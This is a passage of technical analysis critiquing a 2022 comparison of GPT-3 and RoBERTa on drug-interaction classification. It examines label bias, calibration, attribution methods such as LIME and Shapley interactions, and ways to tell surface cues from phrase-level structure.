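| Content of the sentence | GPT-3's label | Words that most affected RoBERTa | Words that most affected GPT-3 |
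|---|---|---|---|
| Other strong inhibitors of the enzyme CYP3A4, with six examples in brackets, should behave similarly | Mechanism | "of CYP3A4 (e.g.," | "expected to behave similarly" |
| Drugs that CYP3A4 breaks down, with sixteen examples, may reach higher blood levels when taken with saquinavir | Int | "CYP3A4 (eg," | "channel", "quinidine", "carbamazepine", "metabolized", and an opening phrase about missing studies |
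| Two resins can bind thiazide diuretics and reduce their absorption | Mechanism | The whole phrase about binding and absorption, fairly evenly | "binding", "diuretic", "gastrointestinal" |
| MAO inhibitors, with five examples, may increase the chance of side effects when taken with L-tryptophan | Effect | "with L-tryptophan" | "inhibitors", "Using", "increase" |

In the first sentence, the pair to classify was clarithromycin and nelfinavir, two of the six examples listed. The words "of CYP3A4 (e.g.," mark them as members of one class, so the correct label is none. The researchers took RoBERTa's response to these words as a sign that it correctly understood the sentence's structure. They considered the phrase GPT-3 responded to much less relevant to how the two drugs relate. In the third sentence, they saw RoBERTa using a broad phrase where GPT-3 used single words. They concluded overall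 that GPT-3 is more prone to spurious surface signals and therefore does badly on the none class.

The researchers' argument about the fourth sentence is the most interesting one because they specify in advance what a good reader should do. Without "with L-tryptophan", the sentence would warn that using these medicines may increase the chance of side effects. The researchers read this as an interaction among the medicines, so removing the phrase ought to change the label, and it did strongly affect RoBERTa's prediction. But the shortened sentence could also mean that each medicine has side effects when taken alone. LIME also filled the gap where the phrase had been, so RoBERTa never saw the shortened sentence as a reader would.

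RoBERTa's response to "(e.g.," has a second possible explanation. The saquinavir sentence lists sixteen drugs or drug groups in brackets. On a plain reading, each interacts with saquinavir, which makes 16 interacting pairs, while the 120 pairs within the list do not interact. If the training data has many such lists, a model could learn "e.g." as a surface cue for the label "none", much as it might learn "inhibit" as a cue for "mechanism".

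### Scores for different labels

A more basic problem with the none sentences is that the two models' scores explain different labels. RoBERTa labelled these sentences correctly, so its scores show which words supported none, while GPT-3's show which words supported the label it wrongly chose (mechanism, effect or int). Words like "increase" will tend to support an interaction, and words that mark a list or bring in a third drug will tend to support none. A single model would probably show the same contrast if it were scored first for one label and then for the other.

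An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Two models must choose between mechanism and none for caffeine and theobromine in the grepafloxacin sentence. Both use the same formula:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{mechanism})}{p(\text{none})} = b + 2\,z_{\text{inhibit}} - 2\,z_{\text{and}}$$

Here $z$ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is missing. Both models treat "inhibit" as evidence for mechanism and treat "and", which joins the two drugs, as equally strong evidence for none. They differ only in the constant $b$, which is −1 for model A and 1 for model B. On the full sentence, A gives none a probability of 0.73, and B gives mechanism a probability of 0.73. The leave-one-out scores for the label that each model chose are:

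| Word removed | Model A, scored for none | Model B, scored for mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| "inhibit" | −0.22 | 0.46 |
| "and" | 0.46 | −0.22 |

Models A and B use both words in exactly the same way, but B starts out closer to predicting an interaction. That difference would lead anyone comparing the columns to conclude wrongly that A relies on structure and B on a surface cue.

The four interaction sentences don't rule this out. Both models chose the same label for each one, so their scores would match if they used words identically, and the scores did match. Across all eight sentences, the scores match wherever the labels match and nowhere else.

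The L-tryptophan argument has the same weakness. If removing that phrase makes the label "effect" more appropriate, a model that already predicts "effect" should become more confident, and the phrase should get a negative score. The published figures use one colour for words whose removal changes the prediction. If that colour marks only positive scores, GPT-3 could have responded to the phrase just as RoBERTa did without the figures showing it.

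A rerun with the same models and data could settle this by scoring both models on one quantity, such as the log-odds of "none" against the strongest interaction label, whatever each model predicted. It would also include "none" pairs that both models get right, and pairs that only GPT-3 gets right. The published figures from a smaller test on 250 pairs, discussed below, imply that GPT-3 got at least 23 "none" pairs right.

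Using log-odds would also remove the uncertainty about whether the LIME scores used raw or calibrated outputs. Calibration divides the probability $p_y$ of each label $y$ by a constant $c_y$, its value on the empty prompt, so

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{none}}/c_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{mech}}/c_{\text{mech}}} = \log\frac{p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{mech}}} - \log\frac{c_{\text{none}}}{c_{\text{mech}}}$$

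The last term is the same before and after the removal of a word, so it drops out of the word's score.

### Where a bias against none could come from

Model B's constant is an example of label bias, a leaning towards some labels that does not depend on the test sentence. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found three kinds in GPT-3, which favours labels that are frequent among the demonstrations, labels that come near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its pretraining text. On a fact-retrieval test with four demonstrations, half of the answers from a 2.7-billion-parameter version repeated one of the demonstrated answers, when only a quarter should have. On a balanced set of 14 topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist". Reordering four film reviews in the prompt could move the 2.7-billion-parameter version's accuracy from 54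 to 93 percent.

Their remedy is contextual calibration, which Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues adopted. It rescales GPT-3's label probabilities using its output for a content-free text such as "N/A". With one negative and one positive review as demonstrations, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8 percent probability of being positive. After calibration, a review counts as positive only if GPT-3 gives that label more than 61.8 percent. The method raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. The choice of content-free text made some difference. On one set of film reviews, accuracy was 66.5 percent without calibration, 74.2 percent with "N/A", and 79.0 percent with an average over "N/A", a mask token written out as text, and an empty string.

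Calibration may itself create a bias when the task is classifying drug interactions. In review classification, "N/A" is neither good nor bad, so the labels should get equal probabilities. But as a text about drugs, "N/A" states no interaction, so the correct label is "none". Suppose GPT-3 reasonably gives "none" a probability of 0.6 and the other four labels 0.1 each. Calibration treats this difference as bias and divides each label's probability by these values, so "none" then wins only if its original probability is more than six times that of every other label. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues do not report the probabilities GPT-3 gave for the empty prompt, so the size of this effect is unknown.

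Equal probabilities are also a poor target for this dataset, because they make none one label in five when it is the answer for about 85 percent of pairs. The balanced training set builds the same assumption into RoBERTa. If the four interaction types share the remaining 15 percent equally, Bayes' rule says that moving from the balanced mix to the real one should multiply the odds of none against any one type by

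$$\frac{0.85/0.20}{0.0375/0.20} \approx 23$$

A pair with 0.9 for mechanism and 0.1 for none would then have 0.72 for none. So even a model that used every word correctly would predict too many interactions after balanced training. This helps explain the low precision of all four models, but not why GPT-3 was worse than the encoders.

The retrieval step might explain the result. Only about 20 of the 100 training examples are "none" pairs, so five demonstrations drawn at random would all have other labels 32 percent of the time. Drawing them by similarity may make this worse, because "none" examples are hard to retrieve. Retrieval also compares whole sentences, so all six pairs in the grepafloxacin sentence would get the same demonstrations, although two of them have a different label from the other four. The researchers suggested that retrieval focused on the two drugs would probably work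 better.

A label that is missing from the demonstrations can almost disappear from a model's answers. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports that six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters fell to 12 percent accuracy or less when all demonstrations shared one label. Even when the labels were nonsense words, 42 to 67 percent of the probability went to those words. GPT-3 is much larger than these models, so the effect on it may have been weaker.

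### How much of the failure comes from the set-up?

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues ran an ablation study on one training set and 250 validation pairs, switching off retrieval and calibration separately and together. The four recalls they report are possible only if 50 of those pairs interact, so we can calculate how many pairs GPT-3 labelled "none". With both techniques on, recall was 68.0 percent and precision 16.1 percent. GPT-3 therefore got 34 interactions right out of about 211 that it predicted, and labelled the other 39 pairs "none".

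| Demonstrations | Calibration | None answers (200 would be correct) | Interactions found (of 50) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | Yes | 39 | 34 | 26.1 |
| Random | Yes | 42 | 24 | 18.6 |
| Retrieved | No | 37 | 31 | 23.6 |
| Random | No | 75 | 19 | 16.9 |

Either technique alone cut the number of "none" answers by nearly half. Both also raised F1, since F1 counts correctly identified interactions but not correct "none" answers. The researchers reasonably kept the techniques because they improved the score, but this made GPT-3 less likely to answer "none".

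The set-up therefore explains part of the failure, but GPT-3 still gave only 75 "none" answers with both techniques off. The set-up could still have affected that count, because the random demonstrations came from the balanced set. The prompt may have contributed too. One of the two wordings the researchers tried asks how the two drugs interact, which assumes that they do, and both wordings end with "Interaction:".

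Another experiment in the same paper suggests that demonstrations can strongly affect how often GPT-3 gives an empty answer. The models had to list the diseases named in a sentence, and up to half of the sentences named none. When the researchers removed those sentences from the dataset, GPT-3's recall rose from 35.0 to 59.3 percent, and RoBERTa's from 68.7 to 72.9 percent. Recall depends only on sentences that name a disease, so removing the others from the test set can't explain the rise. The likely cause is that the prompts no longer contained demonstrations with an empty answer. GPT-3 gave the empty answer too often in that experiment, whereas it gives it too rarely in the classification task, but the demonstrations could be responsible in both cases.

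Wan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-RE*, tested the retrieval explanation directly with text-davinci-003, a later version of GPT-3. They too found that it assigned relations to pairs that had none, and they attributed this to retrieving demonstrations by sentence similarity. They then retrieved demonstrations using vectors from an encoder fine-tuned to classify such pairs. On a set of scientific abstracts in which about 90 percent of pairs have no relation, this raised F1 from 21.0 to 69.0, slightly above the encoder's own 68.5. The result is strong evidence that the choice of demonstrations matters, but weaker evidence that GPT-3 infers relations well from the sentences themselves, because the encoder had trained on almost 17,000 labelled examples and GPT-3 may have partly copied the labels of well-chosen neighbours. GPT-3 still did worse than the encoder on pairs without a relation,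 even with the better demonstrations.

Wan and colleagues also found that GPT-3 beat fine-tuning on a general-domain dataset when fewer than about 650 training examples were available, the opposite of the 2022 result. They suggest that the difference may come from the subject matter and the share of pairs without a relation, which was only 17 percent in their dataset.

One could separate GPT-3's label bias from its use of words by running it several times, with zero to five "none" examples among its five demonstrations, and using the same demonstrations for every test pair within a run. If GPT-3's answers shift towards "none" as these examples are added while the word scores, measured in log-odds, stay the same, the shortage of "none" answers comes from bias. Keeping the demonstrations fixed within a run matters because a model's bias depends on its prompt. *Surprise Calibration for Better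 In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the bias as harder to estimate when each input has its own demonstrations.

Fixed demonstrations also allow a test that a constant bias cannot affect. One would rank all test pairs by GPT-3's log-odds of none and check how well the ranking separates the none pairs from the others, then do the same for RoBERTa. If GPT-3's ranking were as good as RoBERTa's, its errors on the none class would come from a badly placed threshold, and surface cues would not be needed to explain them. If the ranking were much worse, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues' explanation would be more plausible.

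Balancing the labels in the prompt would probably not be enough. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) reports models that collapse onto certain labels even when the demonstrations are strictly balanced. The effect also need not be symmetrical. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), demonstrations skewed towards acceptance made a grading model accept far more answers, while an equal skew towards rejection left its verdicts close to the human consensus. Newer models may be less sensitive to the label mix, according to work cited in *BiasICL* (2025), so a rerun on a current model might find a smaller effect than the one in 2022.

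*TriCalRAG* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing faults in computer systems, sets a precedent for using calibration to test the explanation. It compares raw outputs with contextual calibration and batch calibration to see whether label bias accounts for extremely lopsided predictions. Batch calibration estimates the bias from the model's average prediction over many unlabelled inputs, so it would avoid the "N/A" problem. On the drug-interaction dataset, however, a good model's average prediction should be mostly "none", and correcting it towards equal label shares would bring the bias back. The calculation would therefore have to include the real label proportions.

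### Names and placeholders

GPT-3 saw the two drug names where RoBERTa saw placeholders, and the names may have affected its answer. The first none sentence describes both drugs, clarithromycin and nelfinavir, as strong inhibitors of CYP3A4, and texts in GPT-3's training data may have described them as interacting. GPT-3 could then have answered "mechanism" because of those texts and not because of the phrase "expected to behave similarly". LIME could not detect this because the researchers never removed the drug names. Wan and colleagues suspect something similar in their own data, where GPT-3 tended to predict a relation for pairs whose real relation was not among the permitted labels.

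Second, the placeholders make structure easier for RoBERTa to use. In its input, two special tokens inside the brackets after "e.g." mark the position of the relevant pair. GPT-3 has to match the names in the question to two of the six names in the list. If RoBERTa uses the brackets and GPT-3 doesn't, the difference may come from the input format and have little to do with fine-tuning or prompting.

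A rerun could give each model both kinds of input. GPT-3 would get the same placeholders in the test sentence, the question and the demonstrations, and a second RoBERTa would train on sentences with the real names, marked to show which pair to classify. A simple extra check would be to give GPT-3 the two names with "N/A" in place of the sentence. If its answers varied a lot from pair to pair, the names alone would be influencing them.

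### The filler, the window and the scaling

The use of the word BLANK to fill gaps in GPT-3's input is a minor concern. The researchers report that other fillers made no large difference to GPT-3's scores, although they give no figures. Plain deletion, or the same filler word for both models, would remove the remaining doubt.

The three-token window can't produce a difference between the models by itself, because the researchers used it on both. It does spread credit from a word to its neighbours, but that can't fully explain why RoBERTa's scores covered the whole phrase about binding and absorption in the resin sentence. The phrase has eleven words, and the window reaches only two words to either side of an important one.

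The scaling is a better candidate explanation. Dividing each sentence's scores by the largest one makes weak effects look strong. Suppose RoBERTa was so sure of the label "none" for the resin sentence that removing any part of the phrase lowered its probability by only about 0.01. Drops of 0.008, 0.010 and 0.009 would become 0.8, 1 and 0.9 after scaling, and the phrase would appear evenly coloured in the figure. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues read the even colouring as reliance on broad phrase-level information, but a prediction that hardly depends on any of the words would look the same. Reporting the unscaled drops would distinguish the two cases, and would need no new queries if the researchers kept their raw outputs.

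### Eight examples and no measure of agreement

The researchers judged agreement by eye and computed no statistic. They presented the sentences as illustrations without explaining how they chose them, so the sample doesn't show how often the pattern occurs in the rest of the test set. It also leaves out every none pair that RoBERTa got wrong, which by the estimate above is more than a third of all none pairs. RoBERTa's attribution scores on those pairs would show whether it also relies on words like "increase" when it fails.

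A larger sample would have been inexpensive. If the window moves one word at a time, a thirty-word sentence takes about 30 queries, so 100 randomly chosen pairs would take about 3,000. Splitting those results by correct label and by which model was right would show whether GPT-3 and RoBERTa diverge on none pairs in general or only where they give different answers. OpenAI withdrew the original davinci model in January 2024, so the test now requires a different model. It could still check the claim about few-shot prompting, but not the original scores.

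## How can a surface cue be told from phrase-level structure?

In the 2022 comparison, RoBERTa's scores were spread fairly evenly over a long phrase in the resin sentence, and Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues took this as a sign that the model used phrase-level information. But scores can be spread this way even if the model uses the words as separate cues, or relies on only one of them.

### Three models with the same heatmap

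Suppose a model's output depends on two words. It is 0 when both are absent and 1 when both are present. With only one word present, the output could still be 0 if the model needs both, 1 if either is enough, or 0.5 if each adds one half.

| Rule | Output with one word | Shapley values | Leave-one-out scores | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model needs both words | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
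| Either word is enough | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | −1 |
| Each word adds one half | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |

A word's Shapley value averages what the word contributes when it is added before the other word and when it is added after. If the model needs both words, the first one added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. If either word is enough, the first contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. Each word's average is 0.5 in all three models, so their Shapley heatmaps look the same.

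The interaction is the part of the joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects:

$$f(\text{both}) - f(\text{first only}) - f(\text{second only}) + f(\text{neither})$$

The interaction is positive when the two words together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, and negative when they are redundant. Only the model with an interaction of 1 could be said to use the phrase as a unit.

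Leave-one-out scores differ between the three models, but a model that ignores both words would also get scores of 0 and 0, so it helps to compute Shapley values too. In this example, the interaction equals twice the difference between a word's leave-one-out score and its Shapley value. In a longer sentence, that difference combines the word's interactions with all the others, so it can show that the word interacts with other words but not which ones.

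Scoring the phrase as a whole does not distinguish a surface cue from phrase-level structure. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to score a larger unit, either by adding up the scores of its words or by removing the whole unit at once. Removing whole units takes fewer queries. With ten words grouped into four phrases, exact Shapley values take 16 queries instead of 1,024. But both methods give the two-word phrase a score of 1 under all three rules.

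The three-token window of the 2022 study is a partial exception. If the two words are neighbours and the window moves one word at a time, four windows include at least one of the words, and only the middle two include both. If the model needs both words, the output would drop by 1 for all four windows. If either word is enough, it would drop by 1 for the middle two and not at all for the outer two. If each word adds one half, it would drop by 1 for the middle two and by 0.5 for the outer two. The raw outputs might therefore distinguish the three cases, but LIME's regression has no interaction term, and the published heatmaps show only its fitted scores.

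### Measuring interactions in a full sentence

In a longer sentence, the interaction between two words can depend on which other words are present. The Shapley interaction index averages over these contexts. For words $i$ and $j$ in a sentence with $d$ removable words, Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, use a form equivalent to

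$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i,j\}) - f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S \cup \{j\}) + f(S)\big]$$

Calculating the interaction index exactly takes the same queries as exact Shapley values, so for ten words, 1,024 outputs are enough for all 45 pairs. Measuring an interaction only in the otherwise intact sentence takes just four queries for one pair. This doesn't measure the interaction in other contexts, but it keeps the altered texts close to normal ones.

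Chen and colleagues use interactions to break a text into phrases. Their method, HEDGE, starts with the whole text, measures the interaction between the two parts at every possible split, and cuts where it is weakest. It then splits each part the same way until only single words remain. Each part's score is the model's output for the predicted label on that part alone minus its highest output for any other label. In one positive film review, HEDGE identified "not a bad" as a key phrase for BERT, which classified the review correctly. An LSTM, an older kind of network, did not capture the interaction between "not" and "bad" and classified the review as negative. The 2022 comparison was designed to find this sort of difference, but the evidence here also comes from a single sentence.

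HEDGE saves queries by considering only neighbouring parts when it computes an interaction. It also splits the text only into contiguous spans, and *PE* (2024), which presents a rival method, objects that this misses interactions between non-adjacent words. That matters for drug lists such as the one in the grepafloxacin sentence, where five words separate "inhibit" from "theobromine".

Ju and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules*, drop this restriction, which makes the search slower. The evidence that HEDGE picks better words than LIME is mixed. When Chen and colleagues deleted the 20 percent of words with the highest scores from short film reviews, BERT's probability fell by 0.479 with HEDGE's scores and by only 0.134 with LIME's. In similar tests by Ju and colleagues, LIME came out slightly ahead of HEDGE, with an average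 of 56.2 against 54.7, and their own method reached 62.8.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) finds interactions between words in texts of about 1,000 words, whereas earlier interaction methods stopped at about 20. It gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress", where word-by-word methods assign positive scores to "never" and "fails" but miss the double negative. SPEX assumes that only a few interactions matter. It writes the model's output as a sum of terms, each of which depends on whether an odd or even number of words from a small set is missing. It then chooses which words to leave out so that a decoding algorithm from telecommunications can find the large terms. SPEX needs only the model's outputs, so Kang and colleagues could also apply it to GPT-4o mini, a closed model.

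SPEX needs about 20,000 queries for a text of 100 words. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts this roughly tenfold. The paper observes that if three words interact strongly, pairs of those words usually do too. Decision trees are good at learning such patterns, so ProxySPEX trains a set of trees to imitate the model's outputs on damaged texts and extracts the interactions from them.

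The trees only approximate the model, so their interactions may differ from the model's. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which adds a correction. It computes the interaction index exactly for the trees, estimates it for the remaining error, and adds the two. ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. The correction becomes noisy as texts get longer, and Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features, which would suit many of the drug sentences. The user sets the number of queries, and one example in the paper used 2,048.

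| Method | Queries, 10 words | Queries, 30 words |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, in the intact sentence only | 56 | 466 |
| Shapley interaction index, exact | 1,024 | 1,073,741,824 |
| HEDGE, one neighbour on each side | at most about 740 | at most about 7,000 |
| SPEX, default settings | no saving over exact | about 19,000 |
| ProxySPEX | about 70 to 270 | about 300 to 1,200 |

The figures for SPEX and ProxySPEX come from applying the papers' formulas to short sentences. Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX only on inputs with at least 60 features, so its accuracy on a ten-word sentence is uncertain.

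### A large interaction can still come from surface cues

A classifier could predict mechanism whenever "inhibit" and "metabolism" both occur, anywhere and in any order. Their interaction would be 1 because the prediction requires both words, but the classifier would still wrongly link caffeine to theobromine.

The size of an interaction also depends on the scale of the output. Suppose the log-odds of a label start at −4 and each of two words adds 3. On the log-odds scale, the interaction is zero. The probabilities are 0.02 with neither word, 0.27 with one and 0.88 with both, so the interaction on the probability scale is 0.36. Log-odds seem the better choice because using them avoids mistaking the nonlinearity of the final softmax for an interaction between the words.

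Some interaction between words is probably unavoidable in RoBERTa and GPT-3. Both are transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different tokens by taking weighted averages. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single-layer transformer cannot represent a model that adds up word scores. If a text consists of one word repeated, the average is the same however often the word occurs, so the output doesn't change, while a sum would keep growing. The proof ignores word positions, but the paper's experiments with ordinary language models agreed with it.

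One proposal gives each word two scores, a value for its effect on its own and an importance that sets its weight when the values are averaged. Two words with a value of 1 then produce an output of 1 whether they appear separately or together. If the output without them is 0, their interaction is −1, even though the model doesn't treat them as a phrase. A sensible check would be to compare interactions within a phrase with those between unrelated words in the same sentence.

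### Changing the sentence instead

We can also test for structure without attributions by editing a sentence so that a cue and the structure support different labels. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020) have experts write small variations of a test example to see whether the model's label changes when the correct label does. Adversarial examples, by contrast, change the model's label while the correct label stays the same.

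*Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2022) gives an example from SNLI, a dataset in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Opposites such as "black" and "white" are a strong cue for contradiction. In one pair, the first sentence describes two black dogs on a beach and the second describes the dogs playing with a ball. Friedman and colleagues changed "ball" to "white ball", which doesn't create a contradiction because the colours describe different things.

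They built 281 groups of such edits from examples that BERT had classified correctly. In 71.1 percent of the groups, at least one edit made BERT predict a contradiction. The error rate for single sentences must be lower, since one error counted against the whole group. Still, BERT often seems to have relied on the presence of opposites, regardless of what they described. An attribution method would probably highlight "black" and "white" both here and in a real contradiction, and the two words would probably interact in both. Friedman and colleagues similarly complain that heatmaps highlight words without showing how they are connected.

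Shuffling tests whether a model uses word order. Chen and colleagues took the most important phrase in each review, put its words back at random places in the text, and repeated this 100 times. Because all the words are still there, a model that ignores order would give the same output. On average, BERT's probability for its original label fell by 0.124 on short reviews and 0.103 on long ones, while the LSTM's fell by 0.020 and 0.050. BERT therefore depended more on the arrangement of these words, but its probability may have fallen partly because the shuffled text is odd. Shuffling an unimportant phrase of the same length would show how much of the fall is due to this.

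A third option is to keep the sentence intact and ask about a different pair of entities, as Rosenman and colleagues did with their sentences about births and marriages. They also tested a version of SpanBERT trained on question answering instead of relation labels, turning each relation into questions such as "Who founded FB?". Its accuracy on pairs without the relation was 78.7 percent, against 42.5 percent for the version trained on relation labels, but it did worse on pairs with the relation (71.5 against 89.7 percent). Both versions used the same pretrained encoder. How much a model relies on cues can therefore depend heavily on its training data and on how the task is phrased, so it is risky to attribute a difference in that reliance to fine-tuning or prompting in general.

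### A test for the drug lists

A test on the drug sentences has to separate at least two possible cues, "inhibit" for the label "mechanism" and "e.g." for the label "none". The design below crosses them and uses invented drug names A, B and C so that GPT-3 can't draw on information about real drugs from its training data.

| Sentence | Pair | Correct label | Label if "inhibit" decides | Label if "e.g." overrides "inhibit" |
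|---|---|---|---|---|
| A may inhibit the metabolism of some stimulants (e.g., B and C). | A and B | Mechanism | Mechanism | None |
| The same | B and C | None | Mechanism | None |
| A may inhibit the metabolism of B and C. | A and B | Mechanism | Mechanism | Mechanism |
| The same | B and C | None | Mechanism | Mechanism |

A model that uses either cue alone gets two of the four rows right, and so does a model that always answers "none". Only a model that accounts for which drugs the verb connects gets all four.

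GPT-3's reluctance to answer none could spoil a comparison of accuracy, so it is better to compare changes in the log-odds of none against mechanism. Call these $L_1$ to $L_4$ for the four rows. The effect of the pair and the effect of the list marker are

$$\text{pair} = \frac{(L_2 - L_1) + (L_4 - L_3)}{2}, \qquad \text{marker} = \frac{(L_1 - L_3) + (L_2 - L_4)}{2}$$

A constant bias towards either label cancels out of both the pair effect and the marker effect. RoBERTa would show a large pair effect and a small marker effect if it used the structure of the list, but a large marker effect if it had learned "e.g." as a cue.

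In the table, B and C always stand close together, so a model could pass by treating neighbouring drugs as unrelated. That shortcut would fail on a sentence such as "In patients who take B or C, A may inhibit the metabolism of these stimulants", where C and A are neighbours and do interact. Swapping names can also show whether a model uses word order. If A and B change places in "A may inhibit the metabolism of B and C", the correct label for B and C changes from none to mechanism, but a model that ignores word order must give the same answer both times because the words are the same.

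Real sentences allow similar edits. Changing "like other quinolones" to "unlike other quinolones" in the grepafloxacin sentence changes the label for quinolones and caffeine from mechanism to none, but doesn't change the label for grepafloxacin and caffeine. A hundred sentence frames with four rows each would take 400 queries per model, less than a tenth of the number LIME uses by default to explain one prediction. The demonstrations in GPT-3's prompt should stay the same throughout.

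### Do attributions recover a known cue?

Edited sentences can show that a model relies on a cue. They can also serve to check attribution methods, if the researcher knows in advance which words the model uses. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, arranged this by planting cues in the training data. They took three datasets, two of film reviews and one of toxic comments, and enlarged each by 20 percent with examples that contained artificial tokens and took their label from them. They used three rules:

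- A single token determines the label.
- A token determines the label only if another special token is also present.
- Two tokens determine the label by their order.

They then trained BERT and an LSTM on the mixed data. Both scored at least 99.7 percent on test examples with planted cues, while models trained on the original data scored 50 percent, which is chance level. The planted tokens therefore had to be the most important words. The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top, as a range over the three datasets.

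| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| BERT, LIME with 3,000 texts | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| BERT, Integrated Gradients with a mask baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| LSTM, length of the gradient | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| LSTM, LIME with 3,000 texts | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |

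LIME almost always found a single token but missed about a quarter of the tokens in ordered pairs. With 100 damaged texts instead of 3,000, it found only 44 to 71 percent of those paired tokens in BERT. The 2022 comparison used a version of LIME with few queries to look for phrase-level information, so it may have missed some. The gradient was nearly perfect on BERT but missed about half of the two-token cues in the LSTM. A method can therefore be reliable on one model and poor on another, and a difference between two models' scores may reflect that difference in reliability. Methods can also disagree about the same BERT model. In a film review shown by Bastings and colleagues, the word "eastwood" has the highest score by the length of the gradient and the lowest by LIME.

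An attribution method can score perfectly on this test without showing which rule the model uses. When the rule depends on the order of two tokens, a good method ranks both highest whichever comes first, so the heatmap doesn't show that order matters. Measuring the interaction between the tokens would not show it either, because the model also needs both tokens under the token-in-context rule. To find out, one has to swap the tokens and check whether the label changes.

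Bastings and colleagues reported only one training run per model and left out methods designed to capture interactions. Their planted tokens also predict the label perfectly, which natural cues rarely do. They did not test a prompted model, and because their procedure plants the cue through training, it would not transfer directly to one. One could plant a cue in GPT-3's demonstrations instead, but the model might not rely on it with only five demonstrations.

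### Balancing out the cues in COPA

Planted tokens are artificial, but researchers can also neutralise cues that are already in a dataset. In COPA, a test of causal reasoning, the model reads a premise, such as a man breaking his toe, and chooses the more plausible of two possible causes or effects. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (Kavumba et al., 2019) found that some words were more common in the right answers than in the wrong ones. In 21.2 percent of the training questions, the word "a" occurred in only one of the two alternatives, and that alternative was correct 57.5 percent of the time. RoBERTa-large, the encoder from the drug comparison, reached 59.6 percent when it saw only the alternatives, although chance is 50 percent.

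They called a test question easy if this premise-free model got it right in all three training runs, and hard otherwise. This gave 190 easy questions and 310 hard ones. They then wrote a second premise for each of the 500 training questions so that the wrong alternative became the right one. In the balanced set, every alternative is right once and wrong once, so its words no longer predict the answer.

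| Model and training data | Easy questions | Hard questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, original | 83.9 | 71.9 | 12.0 |
| BERT-large, balanced, same size | 76.8 | 72.8 | 4.0 |
| BERT-large, balanced, all 1,000 | 74.7 | 74.4 | 0.3 |
| RoBERTa-large, original | 91.6 | 85.3 | 6.3 |
| RoBERTa-large, balanced, same size | 87.4 | 85.4 | 2.0 |
| RoBERTa-large, balanced, all 1,000 | 88.9 | 89.0 | −0.1 |

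BERT clearly used the cues when they were available, and did about as well on the hard questions without them. According to the paper's abstract, RoBERTa does not rely on cues, but RoBERTa scored 6.3 points higher on the easy questions than on the hard ones, a statistically significant gap, and the paper's discussion acknowledges some reliance. The gap alone is weak evidence, because an earlier system that had never trained on COPA had the same gap, so the easy questions may be easier for other reasons. The gap disappeared after balanced training, which is better evidence that RoBERTa had used the cues a little.

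Kavumba and colleagues also checked this with attributions, using the length of the gradient. After balanced training, BERT became less sensitive to several of the most predictive words. For "mother", the share of total sensitivity fell from 5.2 to 4.0 percent. RoBERTa's attributions showed no clear trend, even though the accuracy test showed that its gap had closed.

Balancing reduces clarity. When crowdworkers answered a sample of the questions, their agreement (kappa) was 0.97 on the originals and 0.80 on the rewritten ones. Edited drug sentences would need a similar check, preferably by pharmacists.

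Later evidence suggests that RoBERTa makes some use of cues. Friedman and colleagues compared SNLI examples in which a cue supports the correct label with examples in which it does not. When the cue was that the subjects of the two sentences were opposites, such as "man" and "woman", the smaller RoBERTa-base was right on 97.3 percent of the examples where the cue supported the correct label and 76.9 percent of those where it did not. BERT-base was right on 96.9 and 61.5 percent, so RoBERTa was more robust than BERT on this cue, as it was on COPA.

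Friedman and colleagues also tried to repair BERT by giving more weight in training to examples that a simple cue-based model got wrong. The error rate fell from 45.6 to 29.4 percent after they added a misleading adjective, but only from 71.1 to 68.7 percent for the misplaced opposites. They suggest the training data had too few counter-examples for the opposites cue. Any encoder trained on 100 drug sentences could have the same problem, because few of its pairs labeled "none" may come from sentences that state an interaction between other drugs.

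## How should the attributions of two different models be compared?

A researcher can edit sentences to test whether a model relies on a suspected cue. Attributions computed on many ordinary sentences can also reveal unexpected differences between the two models, but only if both models' scores measure the same thing.

### A procedure for two models

The following steps would avoid most of the problems in the 2022 comparison.

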